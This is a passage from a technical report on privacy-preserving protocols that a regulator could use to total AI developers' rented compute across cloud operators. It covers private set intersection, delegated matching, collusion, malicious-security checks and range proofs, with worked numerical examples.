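Screening is harder because nobody supplies the names, so the protocol must match entries without revealing any operator's list to another. The basic version of this problem is private set intersection (PSI), in which two parties find the entries their lists share and learn nothing about the rest.

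### Why hashed names are not private

One shortcut is for the operators to exchange hashes of their customers' identifiers. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same number. Equal hashes would therefore reveal a shared customer, and nobody could run the function backwards to recover the other identifiers.

But anyone can hash a known identifier, and company identifiers are public and few. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code used mainly in finance, covers roughly three million organisations, and anyone can download the whole list. Someone who receives hashed LEIs can hash the full list on an ordinary laptop within seconds and look up each hash. A deliberately slow hash function doesn't help much. If each hash took a full second, three million would take one processor 35 days, but a cloud company with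 1,000 spare processors would need less than an hour.

The operators could mix a shared secret key into every hash. This would stop the regulator from guessing, but not the operators, who all have the key and have the most interest in each other's customers.

Bloom filters have the same weakness. A Bloom filter is a string of bits that records, with some false positives, which entries are in a list. *Input privacy for vertical federated learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes a prize-winning design in which banks combine filters of suspicious accounts and share the result with a payment network. The network can tell with high probability which accounts a bank has flagged. An operator that received a rival's filter could likewise test every company in a public register against it.

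### Matching two lists with two secret keys

*On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, describes an intersection-sum protocol that prevents this kind of guessing. It adds up the values attached to the shared entries without revealing which entries those are. Google uses it to measure how much people who saw an advertisement later spent with the advertiser.

Each party has a secret key, and it blinds a hash by raising it to the power of that key. The order of blinding makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same number once both parties have blinded it. In the example below, A's key is 3, B's key is 5, and the arithmetic is modulo 107:

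| Customer | A's units | B's units | Hash h | h³ (A's key) | h⁵ (B's key) | h¹⁵ (both keys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 310 | 270 | 75 | 81 | 19 | 11 |
| Bank | 30 | 20 | 40 | 14 | 37 | 42 |
| Film studio | 25 | – | 62 | 39 | – | 87 |
| Car maker | – | 45 | 79 | – | 47 | 33 |

1. A blinds the hashes of its three customers and sends B the results in random order: 39, 81, 14.
2. B blinds these again with its own key, shuffles them and returns 42, 87, 11.
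3. B also blinds the hashes of its own customers and sends 47, 19 and 37. To each it attaches the customer's usage figure, encrypted so that only B can read it.
4. A blinds B's three numbers with its own key and gets 33, 11 and 42. The last two are also in the list from step 2, so they belong to shared customers.
5. A adds the two encrypted figures attached to them, using homomorphic encryption, and sends B the result. B decrypts it and gets 290.

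A learns that two customers match but not which two, because B shuffled the list in step 2. B can't test guesses against the numbers it received in step 1, because it would need A's key to blind each guess. With numbers this small, B could try every key, but Google's version uses elliptic curves with 256-bit keys.

The computation is cheap. Ion and colleagues timed the deployed protocol and three alternatives, adding up both parties' work on a single processor core and leaving out the time for sending data:

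| Method | 1,000 entries each | 10,000 entries each | 100,000 entries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed version (Paillier) | 0.8 s, 0.08 MB | 7.5 s, 0.8 MB | 74 s, 8.1 MB |
| Same, with lattice encryption | 0.5 s, 0.14 MB | 4.7 s, 0.9 MB | 47 s, 8.3 MB |
| Based on oblivious transfer | 9.9 s, 1.3 MB | 98 s, 12 MB | 990 s, 123 MB |
| Based on encrypted Bloom filters | 18 s, 8.3 MB | 191 s, 87 MB | 1,988 s, 926 MB |

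At cloud prices, a run with 100,000 entries on each side costs less than a tenth of a cent. Garbled circuits would compute faster but cost at least 20 times as much, because they require sending far more data. Ion and colleagues also chose the deployed version because it was simple enough to explain to every company involved, which would matter to a regulator too.

This protocol doesn't suit a compute threshold, though, because a regulator needs a separate total for each customer, while the protocol gives the single total that an advertiser wants for thousands of shoppers. The 290 units combine the developer's usage with the bank's and leave out A's figures. With lists this short, B can also work out which customers it shares with A, since 270 and 20 are the only figures on its list that add up to 290.

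### Getting a total for each customer

Two protocols from Meta come closer. Both use the same double blinding, and Meta's *Private matching for compute* describes how they work.

Private-ID gives both operators a common list of random identifiers, one for every customer that either of them has, which makes four in the example. Each operator knows which three identifiers belong to its own customers, but not which two are shared. For each identifier, both operators can then enter a figure into a secure sum, using zero if the customer isn't their own. The totals are 580, 50, 25 and 45, and the servers can compare each total with the threshold without revealing the total. In Meta's tests, Private-ID matched 100 million records in an hour.

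PS3I gives the parties secret shares of the figures for the customers they have in common (here, the developer and the bank), without producing a list of those customers. It handled 5 million records in an hour. Customers with only one of the two operators drop out, which does no harm because that operator can check them alone. Both protocols reveal how many customers the operators have in common.

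Both are limited to two parties, however, and running them for every pair of operators would not be enough. In the example, the two largest of the five operators, A and B, together supplied only 580 of the developer's 1,060 units, so no pair would reach the threshold of 1,000.

Ordinary multiparty PSI doesn't solve this either, because it finds only the entries that appear on every list. *Multiparty Private Set Intersection Cardinality and Its Applications* (2024) reports counting the entries common to 16 parties' lists, each with about a million items, in 71 seconds. But that count would leave out a developer that rented from only 15 of the 16 operators. A regulator needs every customer that appears on any list, with that customer's figures added together across operators.

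### Letting outside servers do the matching

Mouris, Masny and colleagues (2024), in *Delegated Private Matching for Compute*, describe a protocol for any number of data owners that fits this task well. They designed it for an advertising platform and many advertisers, but the regulator could take the platform's place and the operators that of the advertisers. An independent body, the delegate, would do the matching:

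1. The regulator prepares a list of companies it wants to check.
2. Each operator blinds its customers' identifiers with a key of its own and splits each usage figure into two shares. It sends everything to the regulator, with the key and one set of shares encrypted for the delegate, and can then go offline.
3. The regulator blinds the identifiers again with its own key. It blinds its own list with that key too and passes everything to the delegate.
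4. The delegate removes the operators' blinding, so that every identifier now carries only the regulator's, and finds the matches.
5. For each company on the regulator's list, the regulator and the delegate end up with shares of the operators' figures, or shares of zero where an operator has no such customer.

The regulator can't tell a share of 310 from a share of zero, so it doesn't learn who rents from whom. The regulator and the delegate can add the shares for each company and compare the total with the threshold. The delegate doesn't see the names, but it learns how many entries any two lists have in common. The regulator shuffles the operators first, though a list's length might still reveal which operator it belongs to. A second version uses another independent server to shuffle the entries, and reveals only how the regulator's list overlaps with all the operators' lists combined.

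This method finds only companies on the regulator's list, but that list can be very long. In a test with a million entries on each side, the party in the regulator's role received 312 megabytes and sent the same amount. At that rate, a regulator could check every organisation with an LEI by sending and receiving about a gigabyte each way, and would miss only customers without an LEI.

Alternatively, the operators could turn their customers' identifiers into pseudonyms with a key that several organisations hold jointly, using what cryptographers call an oblivious pseudorandom function. Suppose two key holders have the keys 3 and 5 from before, and operator C wants the developer's pseudonym. C squares the hash, 75, to hide it, which gives 61 modulo 107. The first key holder raises 61 to the power 3 and gets 34, and the second raises 34 to the power 5 and gets 14. C then undoes the squaring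 and gets 11, the same number that A and B reached. The key holders never see the name or the pseudonym, and C never sees the keys.

The operators can then send their pseudonyms to outside servers with shares of their figures. The servers group the entries by pseudonym, add the shares and test each total against the threshold. An operator that recognises a pseudonym over the threshold tells the regulator the customer's name. The servers learn how many operators each customer uses, and they can follow a customer from quarter to quarter if the keys stay the same. An operator could also request pseudonyms for companies that aren't its customers. The key holders should therefore change the keys for every run and limit how many pseudonyms each operator can request. No operator should run a server, because it would recognise its own customers' pseudonyms in its rivals' lists.

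### Searching for the largest customers

Heavy-hitter protocols search for large entries without starting from a list of names. Mouris, Patton and colleagues (2025), in *Mastic*, designed one for entries with weights, which here would be the units of compute. According to Davis, Mouris and colleagues (2025), in *The Mastic VDAF*, a draft specification, two servers add up the weights of all entries whose identifiers begin with a prefix that the data collector chooses. A regulator could start with short prefixes and extend only those whose total is over 1,000. With three-bit identifiers, and 101 as the developer's, the search might go like this:

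| Prefix | Total units | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | Drop |
| 1 | 1,430 | Extend |
| 10 | 1,130 | Extend |
| 11 | 300 | Drop |
| 100 | 70 | Drop |
| 101 | 1,060 | Report |

Real identifiers would need more bits, but the search would stay small. If all customers together used 5,000 units, at most four prefixes of any given length could exceed 1,000 units.

The regulator learns more than the final answer because it sees the total for every prefix it tries. The 70 units under prefix 100 might belong to a single company that has done nothing to attract attention. A regulator could also enter a company's full identifier as the prefix and learn its exact usage. To prevent both, the servers could compare each total with the threshold before revealing anything, as they would in an ordinary query, and reject queries that skip steps in the search. *PLASMA*, by Mouris, Sarkar and Tsoutsos,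 uses three servers and protects honest participants even if one server and some participants cheat, but it looks for the most common entries rather than those with the largest totals.

### What operators could learn by choosing their lists

The choice between these methods depends partly on who receives the output. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) studies parties that follow a matching protocol exactly but choose their inputs to learn about the other side.

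One of their attacks is on private set union, which shows both parties the combined list but is supposed to hide which entries they share. The attacker takes a list of companies it is curious about and enters only half of them. Any company from the omitted half that appears in the combined list must have come from the other party. A second run with the halves swapped reveals the rest. A minimum list length doesn't prevent this, since both halves can be long. An operator could easily use this attack to find out which companies rent from a competitor.

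Protocols that reveal only a number are also vulnerable, although the attacker usually needs more runs. An operator that entered a single company's name in an intersection-sum would learn from a count of one that the company was its rival's customer. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality* (Miao, Patel and colleagues, 2020) protects that protocol against parties that deviate from its steps, but an operator can enter a one-name list without deviating from them.

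Designs in which operators send in their data and get nothing back avoid this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer outside servers:

| Method | Operators | Result | What else it reveals, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection-sum | Two | One total for all shared customers | Number of shared customers, to both operators |
| Private-ID | Two | A common random identifier for each customer | Number of shared customers, to both operators |
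| PS3I | Two | Shares of the figures for each shared customer | Number of shared customers, to both operators |
| Delegated matching | Any number | Shares of the figures for each company on the regulator's list | Overlaps between lists, to the delegate |
| Joint-key pseudonyms | Any number | The same pseudonym at every operator | How many operators each customer uses, to the servers |
| Heavy hitters | Any number | Identifiers over the threshold | Totals for groups of customers, to the regulator |

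### Subsidiaries, resellers and shell companies

All these methods match only identical identifiers. Ion and colleagues assume the parties already use a common set of identifiers and treat finding one as a separate problem, which is probably the harder one for compute.

Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete records. One operator may have a customer's tax number and web domain, while another has the domain and a bank account. *Private Identity Agreement for Private Set Functionalities* (Kreuter, Patel and Terner, 2020) shows how two parties can privately agree on common identifiers before matching. *Multi-key Private Matching for Compute* (Buddhavarapu, Case and colleagues, 2021) extends the Private-ID protocol to records with several identifiers each.

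Multi-key matching pairs each record with at most one record on the other side, so each operator would first have to merge a customer's accounts. Otherwise, if a developer had two accounts with B, one would go unmatched. The matching also reveals to one party which records share values, though random labels replace the values themselves. Raguso and colleagues found that a party that chooses its own records carefully can use this to reconstruct parts of the other side's records in a single run, so limiting the number of runs would not help. The delegated protocol also accepts several identifiers per customer but returns nothing to the operators, so it seems safer.

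More identifiers don't help when the accounts belong to different legal entities. The developer's subsidiary has its own name, tax number and bank account, so an honest operator will record it as a separate company. In the example, the protocol would count 910 units for one customer and 150 for another, and flag neither. The operators therefore have to match on whoever ultimately controls the customer, and they all need to reach the same conclusion about who that is.

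LEIs would help with ordinary corporate groups. An LEI record can name a company's direct and ultimate parents, so operators could replace each customer's code with its ultimate parent's before matching. But many companies outside finance have no LEI, and some that do are allowed not to name a parent. The parent in an LEI record is the company that includes the subsidiary in its financial statements, which does not identify the person who owns or controls the group (the beneficial owner). Two companies that the same person owns separately would therefore have unrelated codes.

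Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose know-your-customer checks in which chip exporters, in high-risk cases, collect a buyer's registration number, parent companies, subsidiaries, beneficial owners and the size of each holding. Specialised platforms would then search company filings for hidden connections. They rate these checks as moderately effective because they make evasion harder, but a sophisticated buyer can still get through, especially where the platform's data is incomplete or out of date. They also see the checks as a way to screen buyers before a sale, not to monitor them afterwards. An operator renting out chips for a year would have to repeat the checks, since a customer's ownership can change during a training run.

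Operators could check the same developer carefully and still record different owners. Banking rules often count anyone with at least 25% of a company as a beneficial owner, while under accounting rules a parent usually has more than half. If three investors own 40%, 30% and 30% of a developer, an operator using the banking threshold might record three owners and one using the accounting threshold might record none. The law would have to set a single rule, and for joint ventures it might have to count the same compute towards more than one owner.

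Resellers make matching harder because the operator knows only the reseller. Reseller chains can quickly become hard to follow, as the chip trade shows. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors that sell through far more small resellers around the world, and conclude that tracking every chip through its paperwork isn't feasible. A reseller of computing capacity would have to identify its own customers and either pass on their identifiers or submit its own list to the protocol.

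Avellar and Grunewald also propose that cloud companies report each customer's FLOP total twice a year. They note that customers could avoid a limit by spreading work across several companies, so the audits would probably need a platform for sharing information, like those that banks use against fraud. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, likewise call for operators to work together against evasion and ask the US government for guidance on what competition law lets operators share. Such a platform could be based on private matching, but neither paper explains how operators would arrive at the same identifier for a customer.

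The most practical solution may be for the regulator to issue the identifiers. Any company that wanted to rent more than a certain number of chips would first have to declare its owners and obtain a number, which all companies under the same control would share. Operators would ask for this number before renting out the chips, which would make matching exact. Owners would also need to be investigated only once, instead of at every operator. The regulator would learn who planned to rent at that scale, but not from whom or how much. A developer could still lie about its owners, but the law can punish false statements to the regulator.

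### Linking jobs instead of customers

A total for each customer is enough to show that a developer may have passed a threshold. In two situations, the regulator would also need to know whether particular jobs at different operators belonged to the same training run.

The first arises when a developer has passed 1,000 units in total but says that the work went into several models. The regulator can ask for the developer's records, but would need evidence from the operators to check them independently. The second arises when a developer has hidden its ownership so well that the operators record two unrelated customers. The customer records don't connect the two, but the jobs they ran might.

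If the two halves of a run exchange data directly, both operators can record the connection, with the same network addresses and time and about the same data volume. They could match these records privately, much as they match customers. Hashing the addresses would again fail to hide them, since IPv4 allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough to hash every one and compare.

A developer could defeat exact matching by sending the traffic through a third company, so that each operator saw a different address at the other end. Investigators would then have to compare timing, since two halves of one run might start together, send bursts of data at the same intervals and pause together when a chip fails. These patterns would be similar but not identical, and double blinding can't match them because it turns even slightly different records into unrelated numbers. The servers would have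 to measure similarity on secret-shared records, which would take much more computation.

Runs in sequence leave even less evidence. If a developer trains a model with A and fine-tunes it with B, the only necessary link is one transfer of the model. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about two terabytes, which could pass through a storage company or travel on a few hard drives.

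Traffic records also reveal more about a customer than a usage figure does, including whom it communicates with and when. A regulator could reasonably wait to request them until a customer's total usage or other evidence justified an investigation.

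## Collusion and participants who break the protocol

The protocols described so far keep an operator's figure private only if certain participants don't pool their secrets. In most of the worked examples, everyone also followed the instructions. A company that wants to know a rival's figure, or wants a developer to stay under the threshold, has a reason to collude or break the protocol.

### What a coalition can work out from the result

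Suppose the regulator publishes the exact total, 1,060. C, D and E know that they supplied 480 units between them, so they can subtract and learn that A and B supplied 580, though not how the 580 divides. If B joins them, the four know 750 units, and A's figure must be 310. No protocol can prevent this, because it follows from the total itself. A published yes-or-no answer tells them less:

| Coalition | Its own units | After a published total of 1,060 | After a published "over 1,000" |
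|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and E | 480 | A and B supplied 580 | A and B supplied more than 520 |
| B, C, D and E | 750 | A supplied 310 | A supplied more than 250 |

If the regulator keeps the result to itself, the operators can't do either calculation unless someone leaks it. All the servers that hold the shares could still collude to read every figure.

### What each security model guarantees

Cryptographers also consider covert parties, which fall between semi-honest and malicious ones and cheat only if they have a good chance of getting away with it. A protocol with covert security catches each attempt to cheat with a fixed probability, say one half, but an undetected attempt may succeed completely. The risk of being caught could be enough to deter a large company with a reputation to protect.

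The guarantees also depend on how many of the computing parties are corrupt. If five operators send shares to two servers, only the two servers count as parties. An honest majority means that fewer than half the parties are corrupt, so a two-server system has one only if neither server is corrupt.

| Corrupt parties are | With an honest majority | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | Figures stay private and the answer is correct | The same, but most functions need cryptography that a powerful enough computer could break |
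| Covert | A cheat may escape, with a known probability | The same, and a cheat can also stop the computation |
| Malicious | Figures stay private, and the protocol can be built so that a correct answer always arrives | Figures stay private and no wrong answer gets through, but there may be no answer |

In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* that parties can compute every function without any encryption beyond private channels if fewer than half of them are semi-honest colluders, or if fewer than a third are malicious. No protocol in this setting can exceed these limits for all functions. Five operators can therefore tolerate two semi-honest colluders but only one malicious party.

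The limit of a third comes from the difficulty of telling who is lying. Suppose four servers hold Shamir shares that lie on a straight line, so any two servers can recover the total. The shares at positions 1 to 4 are 1,085, 1,110, 1,135 and 1,160, and the line's value at zero is the total, 1,060. If the fourth server reports 1,060 instead of 1,160, the other three shares still lie on one line, so the false share can be identified. With only three servers, if the third reports 1,035 instead of 1,135, the three possible pairs give totals of 1,060, 1,110 and 1,260, and there is no way to tell which pair is honest.

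Cryptography raises the number of dishonest participants a protocol can tolerate. *Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) showed that with cryptography, an honest majority is enough.

The limit of a half applies to functions in general, but not to a plain sum, which is easier than most. With random shares, four colluding operators learn nothing beyond what the total reveals, whatever their computing power. Comparing the total with 1,000, however, involves AND gates, so two servers that do this need cryptography or a dealer they both trust.

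Guaranteeing an answer also weakens privacy, because any group of servers that can finish without the others can also read every figure. A protocol that needs every server is the better choice for a regulator that can fine a company for stalling.

### Quitting with the answer

In the table of random shares, each operator published the sum of its column. Suppose A, B, C and D publish their sums first (1,311, 6,645, 4,918 and 830). E adds its own sum, 7,356, and learns that the total is 1,060, but doesn't publish it. E now knows that a customer has crossed a legal threshold, while the others have only a meaningless partial sum of 3,704. A protocol is fair if either everyone who should get the result does or nobody does.

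Cleve (1986) showed in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that fairness is impossible in general once half the parties may be corrupt. He considered two parties exchanging messages to agree on a random bit. At every point, each has a default bit that it would output if the other quit. The two defaults are independent before the first message and should be equal after the last, so at some stage they must become more likely to agree. A party can look at its own default around that stage and quit if it doesn't like the value. Cleve listed 4r + 1 such strategies for a protocol of r rounds and averaged their effects. If honest parties always agree, at least one strategy shifts the other party's chance of outputting a particular bit by 1/(8r + 2) or more, which is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds.

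Two parties can't compute every function fairly. If they could, they could toss a perfectly fair coin by each entering a random bit and taking the XOR, which Cleve's result rules out. Moran, Naor and Segev stress that exposing the party that quit doesn't solve the problem if the honest party still needs a result.

For a compute threshold, quitting does less damage than the theorem suggests. If the servers send their shares of the answer only to the regulator, a server that quits still leaves the regulator without an answer, but it gains no information by doing so.

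### Catching a changed share

A participant who changes a share does more harm than one who stops responding, because the change can give the regulator a wrong total. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, introduced SPDZ, a protocol that can detect such changes even if all parties but one are malicious.

The servers attach an authentication tag to each secret number, which is the number multiplied by a secret key α. Nobody knows α or the tags, because the servers hold them only as shares. In this simplified example, the arithmetic is modulo the prime 10,007:

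| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,401 | 6,666 | 1,060 |
| Key α | 8,125 | 4,600 | 2,718 |
| Tag (α × total) | 5,208 | 3,863 | 9,071 |

Suppose server 2 reports 6,566 instead of 6,666, so that the total appears to be 960. The check then runs as follows:

1. Each server commits to its share of the tag, for instance by publishing a hash of the share and some random digits. It can't change the share afterwards.
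2. The servers reveal their shares of α and calculate 2,718 × 960, which is 7,460 modulo 10,007.
3. They reveal their shares of the tag, which add up to 9,071. The numbers differ, so the servers stop.

To pass the check, server 2 would have had to lower its tag share by 100 × α, or 1,611, before it knew α. Its chance of guessing that number is one in 10,007, and with a 64-bit prime it is about one in 18 billion billion. Because the check reveals α, the servers need a new key for the next computation.

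Adding the tags of two figures gives the tag of their sum, because α times one figure plus α times the other is α times their sum. Each operator's figure therefore needs a tag only at the start. To tag operator A's figure, 310, the servers prepare a random number with its tag in advance and reveal the number only to A. A announces the difference between 310 and that number, and the servers adjust their shares to match.

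The servers reveal many masked numbers during a comparison, but they can check them all at once by adding them with random weights. Damgård and colleagues use the powers of one random number as weights, which raises the chance that cheating goes undetected to (T + 1)/p for T revealed numbers and a prime p. With 1,000 numbers and a 64-bit prime, that chance is still only about one in 18 million billion. Cheating is more likely to succeed during the preparation, where a party in their implementation had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of faking a proof, though repeating the proofs would make that chance far smaller.

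The servers must also check the random products they use for multiplication. They test one prepared set against another and throw the second away, a step called sacrifice.

Tags give weaker protection when the modulus is a power of two, such as the 4,096 in the comparison example. Adding 2,048 to a share flips the top bit, which reverses the answer. The tag should then change by 2,048 × α, which is 0 modulo 4,096 if α is even and 2,048 if it is odd, so a cheating participant has a one-in-two chance of guessing the right change. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MPC protocols, explains that adding s extra bits to every number, including the key, reduces this chance to 2^−s.

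Garbled circuits need a different check, because the first server could encrypt a circuit that always outputs "not over". In cut-and-choose, the first server sends many copies of the circuit, and the second server opens a random selection to check that they are correct. De Viti and colleagues say that 40 copies are needed to reduce the chance of successful cheating to 2^−40. The 32-bit comparison circuit is about a kilobyte, so 40 copies would take about 40 kilobytes.

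### What the protection costs

Keller (2020), in *MP-SPDZ*, measured the price of each security model by running one program under many protocols. The program trained a small statistical model and needed more than a million secure multiplications. These are the times with up to two corrupt parties:

| Setting | Semi-honest | Malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five parties, honest majority | 17 s | 44 s | 2.6 |
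| Three parties, no honest majority, prime modulus | 563 s | 2,559 s | 4.5 |
| Three parties, no honest majority, modulus 2^64 | 63 s | 1,064 s | 16.8 |

The two covert protocols took 1,770 and 3,843 seconds with three parties. Even the faster one was slower than the malicious protocol with modulus 2^64, so accepting the weaker guarantee would not necessarily save time.

Other conditions can affect a protocol's speed more than its security model does. De Viti and colleagues found that on a slow connection, a three-party protocol with malicious security compared numbers faster than semi-honest garbled circuits because it sent less data. The faster protocol did rely on an honest majority.

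Comparing one total with a threshold takes a few dozen AND gates, not a million multiplications. Even if malicious security multiplied the work by 60, as it did for two servers in the tests by Escudero and colleagues, the regulator would hardly notice the difference. The small saving from semi-honest security therefore doesn't seem worth the weaker protection.

### Naming the cheater

When a tag fails, the honest SPDZ server detects an error and stops. Damgård and colleagues note that their protocol doesn't identify who cheated, and that they don't know how to add this without losing some efficiency. De Viti and colleagues point out that a party can therefore block the result by repeatedly causing aborts.

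A legal system would have a serious weakness if a run could fail without identifying a cheater. A server operator that wanted to protect the developer could corrupt its share every quarter. The regulator would get no result, the two operators would blame each other, and the regulator could fine neither. The system therefore needs identifiable abort, which means that a failed run exposes at least one cheater.

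For a plain sum, identifiable abort is fairly simple. Each operator publishes a commitment to every share it sends. With a suitable commitment scheme, anyone can multiply the five commitments for server 2 to get a commitment to the sum of its shares, 6,666. If server 2 then reports 6,566, it can't show that this number matches the commitment, so everyone can see that it is at fault. In threshold decryption, each key holder similarly has to prove that its partial decryption is correct.

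A server can also claim that it sent a message that never arrived. The servers could settle such disputes by posting all messages, encrypted and signed, to a log that every participant can read. A server whose message is missing at the deadline is then responsible, regardless of the reason. Checking the comparison step is harder, because the servers have to account for many intermediate messages without revealing the secrets behind them.

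Identifying the server doesn't prove that anyone cheated on purpose, because a software fault or a break-in can produce the same wrong number. But the regulator would know whose records to inspect and could replace that server before running the computation again.

### Who would collude

Limiting only the number of corrupt parties treats every combination of that size as equally likely, although some of these companies own parts of others. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* describes a more flexible approach, in which the designer lists the coalitions that the protocol must withstand and specifies which members of each may break the protocol and which only share what they see.

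The most obvious coalition is an operator and a developer it has invested in. They can learn rival operators' figures without attacking the protocol, because the developer has those operators' invoices. If C owns part of the developer, it might ask what the developer rents from A and B. Cryptography can't prevent this, but confidentiality clauses and competition law can discourage it.

The greater concern is that the pair could influence the result. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit from rapid progress in AI. A false report would pass every check described here, because the tags protect whatever number the operator enters. An operator with a stake in a developer should not also run a server, because it could then block the result.

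Some operators are also developers. Heim and colleagues observe that such a company is in effect both customer and supplier, so its records no longer provide an independent check. They suggest that regulators may have to inspect its data centers directly. If the regulator published a rival developer's total, the company would also learn how much compute that rival has, which is another reason to give the result only to the regulator.

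Heim and colleagues propose countering collusion between partners with whistleblower schemes, rules that keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers, and antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. Compliance could be a condition for keeping an operating licence or buying the newest chips. Whistleblowers would be especially useful when two servers run the protocol correctly and exchange their shares afterwards. Tags and proofs reveal altered messages, but no protocol can detect this exchange because it leaves no trace in the computation.

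### When the regulator can demand the keys

The regulator might also break the non-collusion assumption, and it might do so legally. If it runs one of two servers and can order whoever runs the other to hand over that server's shares, it can read every operator's figure.

Governments do use such powers. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They also cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to assist intelligence work when directed. A regulator with similar powers could demand the figures from the operators themselves, however the servers were arranged. The arrangement can only prevent the regulator from obtaining the figures in the ordinary course of its work.

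Having an independent body run the second server helps if the regulator can't appoint that body's director, cut its budget or take away its licence. An audit office that answers to parliament meets these conditions better than an auditing firm that depends on government contracts, but both have to obey a court order.

A law could forbid anyone to demand shares or keys, and forbid courts to accept them as evidence. US law gives similar protection to the copies that companies keep of their census reports. But a legislature can withdraw such protection, as Congress did in 1942 when it lifted the confidentiality of census data. The Census Bureau then gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. A ban would therefore protect operators more reliably from an overreaching regulator than from a government in an emergency.

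Deleting the shares after each run protects past figures better, because nobody can hand over deleted shares. But the operators would have to trust the servers to delete them, and an order issued before the run could require a server to keep them. If the law also requires a permanent record for auditors, the servers can keep commitments and signed results instead of the shares.

Public logs would help reveal misuse of the official system. The servers could publish a signed entry for every run, with the date, the legal basis and a commitment to the developer's name and the threshold. An auditor could then compare the entries with the approvals and find any unauthorised query. But a secret order to copy the shares would not appear in the logs.

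Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which runs programs in a sealed part of a chip, could prevent governments from forcing companies to hand over sensitive data. A server could keep its shares inside such a chip, with a program that releases only the server's share of the answer. The server's staff would then have nothing readable to surrender, but the operators would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which a government can also pressure.

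## False figures and missing operators

All these defences protect a figure only after an operator has entered it. Even a protocol secure against malicious parties accepts whatever number an operator enters, just as a trusted party would. If operator A enters 240 units instead of 310, the total is 990 and the regulator is told "not over".

Cryptography can check the form of a figure without revealing it, for example by showing that it isn't negative. Checking whether the figure is true requires evidence from outside the protocol, such as invoices or chip counts.

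### Proving that a secret figure is within limits

Without a check on the form of its input, an operator can hide more than its own usage. Shares work modulo q, so a number slightly below q acts as a negative number. With the prime modulus 10,007, E could enter 9,707, which is the same as −300. The total would fall to 670, because E would omit its own 90 units and cancel 300 that other operators had reported correctly. The servers wouldn't detect this, since a share of 9,707 looks as random as a share of 90.

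A range proof shows that a secret number lies between two limits. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, designed one for secret shares, and the draft standard by Barnes and colleagues builds on it. With limits of 0 and 511, it works roughly as follows:

1. A writes 310 as nine bits, 100110110, and sends each server shares of the figure and of every bit.
2. The servers check that the bits add up to the figure, since 256 + 32 + 16 + 4 + 2 = 310. Each server can do its part of this sum on its own shares.
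3. The servers check that every bit b is really 0 or 1, by testing whether b × (b − 1) = 0.

Nine bits can represent at most 511, so to enter 9,707, E would have to submit a value other than 0 or 1 for at least one bit.

Step 3 needs a multiplication for every bit, which would normally require extra messages between the servers. Prio gives most of this work to the operator. A draws a polynomial f through the nine bits, so that f(1) is the first bit, f(2) the second, and so on. It draws another, g, through the bits minus 1, and sends the servers shares of the product, h. The servers can work out their shares of f and g from the shares of the bits. They check that h is zero at the points 1 to 9, then pick a random number r and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r), which takes one multiplication instead of nine.

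If E used 5 as a bit, f × g would be 5 × 4 = 20 at that point, but h would have to be zero there for E to pass the check. So h would not be the product of f and g, and f × g could equal h at only a few values of r. By Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's formula, the chance of passing with nine bits is at most 19/p for a prime p, or about one in a billion billion for a 64-bit prime.

The upper limit doesn't have to be one less than a power of two. For a limit of 400, the top bit can count for 145 instead of 256, so that the nine bits add up to at most 400. Barnes and colleagues need only nine values for such a limit, half as many as in their earlier drafts.

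Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested Prio on five servers in the US and Europe. In their smallest statistical test, the servers handled 2,608 submissions per second with range proofs and 2,687 without, while a system with no privacy handled 14,688. In the largest test, the proofs cut the rate by about half. When the servers only added up numbers, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, and a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. For five operators with one figure each, either kind of proof would be fast enough.

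### What to do with an invalid figure

Later systems provide range proofs for single-server protocols. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes one that removes participants whose proofs fail and adds up the rest, so cheating participants can affect the sum only by misreporting within the permitted range. It takes three rounds regardless of the number of participants, whereas the best earlier system with the same guarantee needed more rounds as the group grew. Each participant does about 1.6 times as much computing as in that earlier system.

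When the total is checked against a compute threshold, the run should stop if any figure is invalid or missing. Otherwise A could lower the total to 750 by deliberately sending a faulty proof.

A proof can fail even if the operator is honest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge that in Prio, a dishonest server can make the honest ones reject a valid submission. If anyone could check the proof, the operator could settle the dispute by showing that its figure was valid. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a design with such proofs, in which participants publish signed commitments to their numbers and prove that the committed numbers are within the limits.

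### Why a plausible lie still passes

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh use the example of cars that report their speed to show the limits of range proofs. If the system allows speeds of up to 200 km/h, a car can't report 100,000 km/h, but it can still report a false speed below that limit.

For compute, the upper limit could be the amount the operator's chips could have done at full speed, which is about 770 units for the 20,000 chips that A rented out. The lower limit has to be zero because many operators will never have dealt with the developer. A can therefore enter any figure from 0 to 770. These limits stop A from cancelling other operators' figures but not from hiding its own.

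The lie doesn't need to be large. Someone has to remove 60 units to bring the total down to 1,000:

| Who understates | Reduction in its own figure |
|---|---|
| A alone | 19% |
| B alone | 22% |
| C alone | 25% |
| D alone | 40% |
| E alone | 67% |
| All five equally | 6% |

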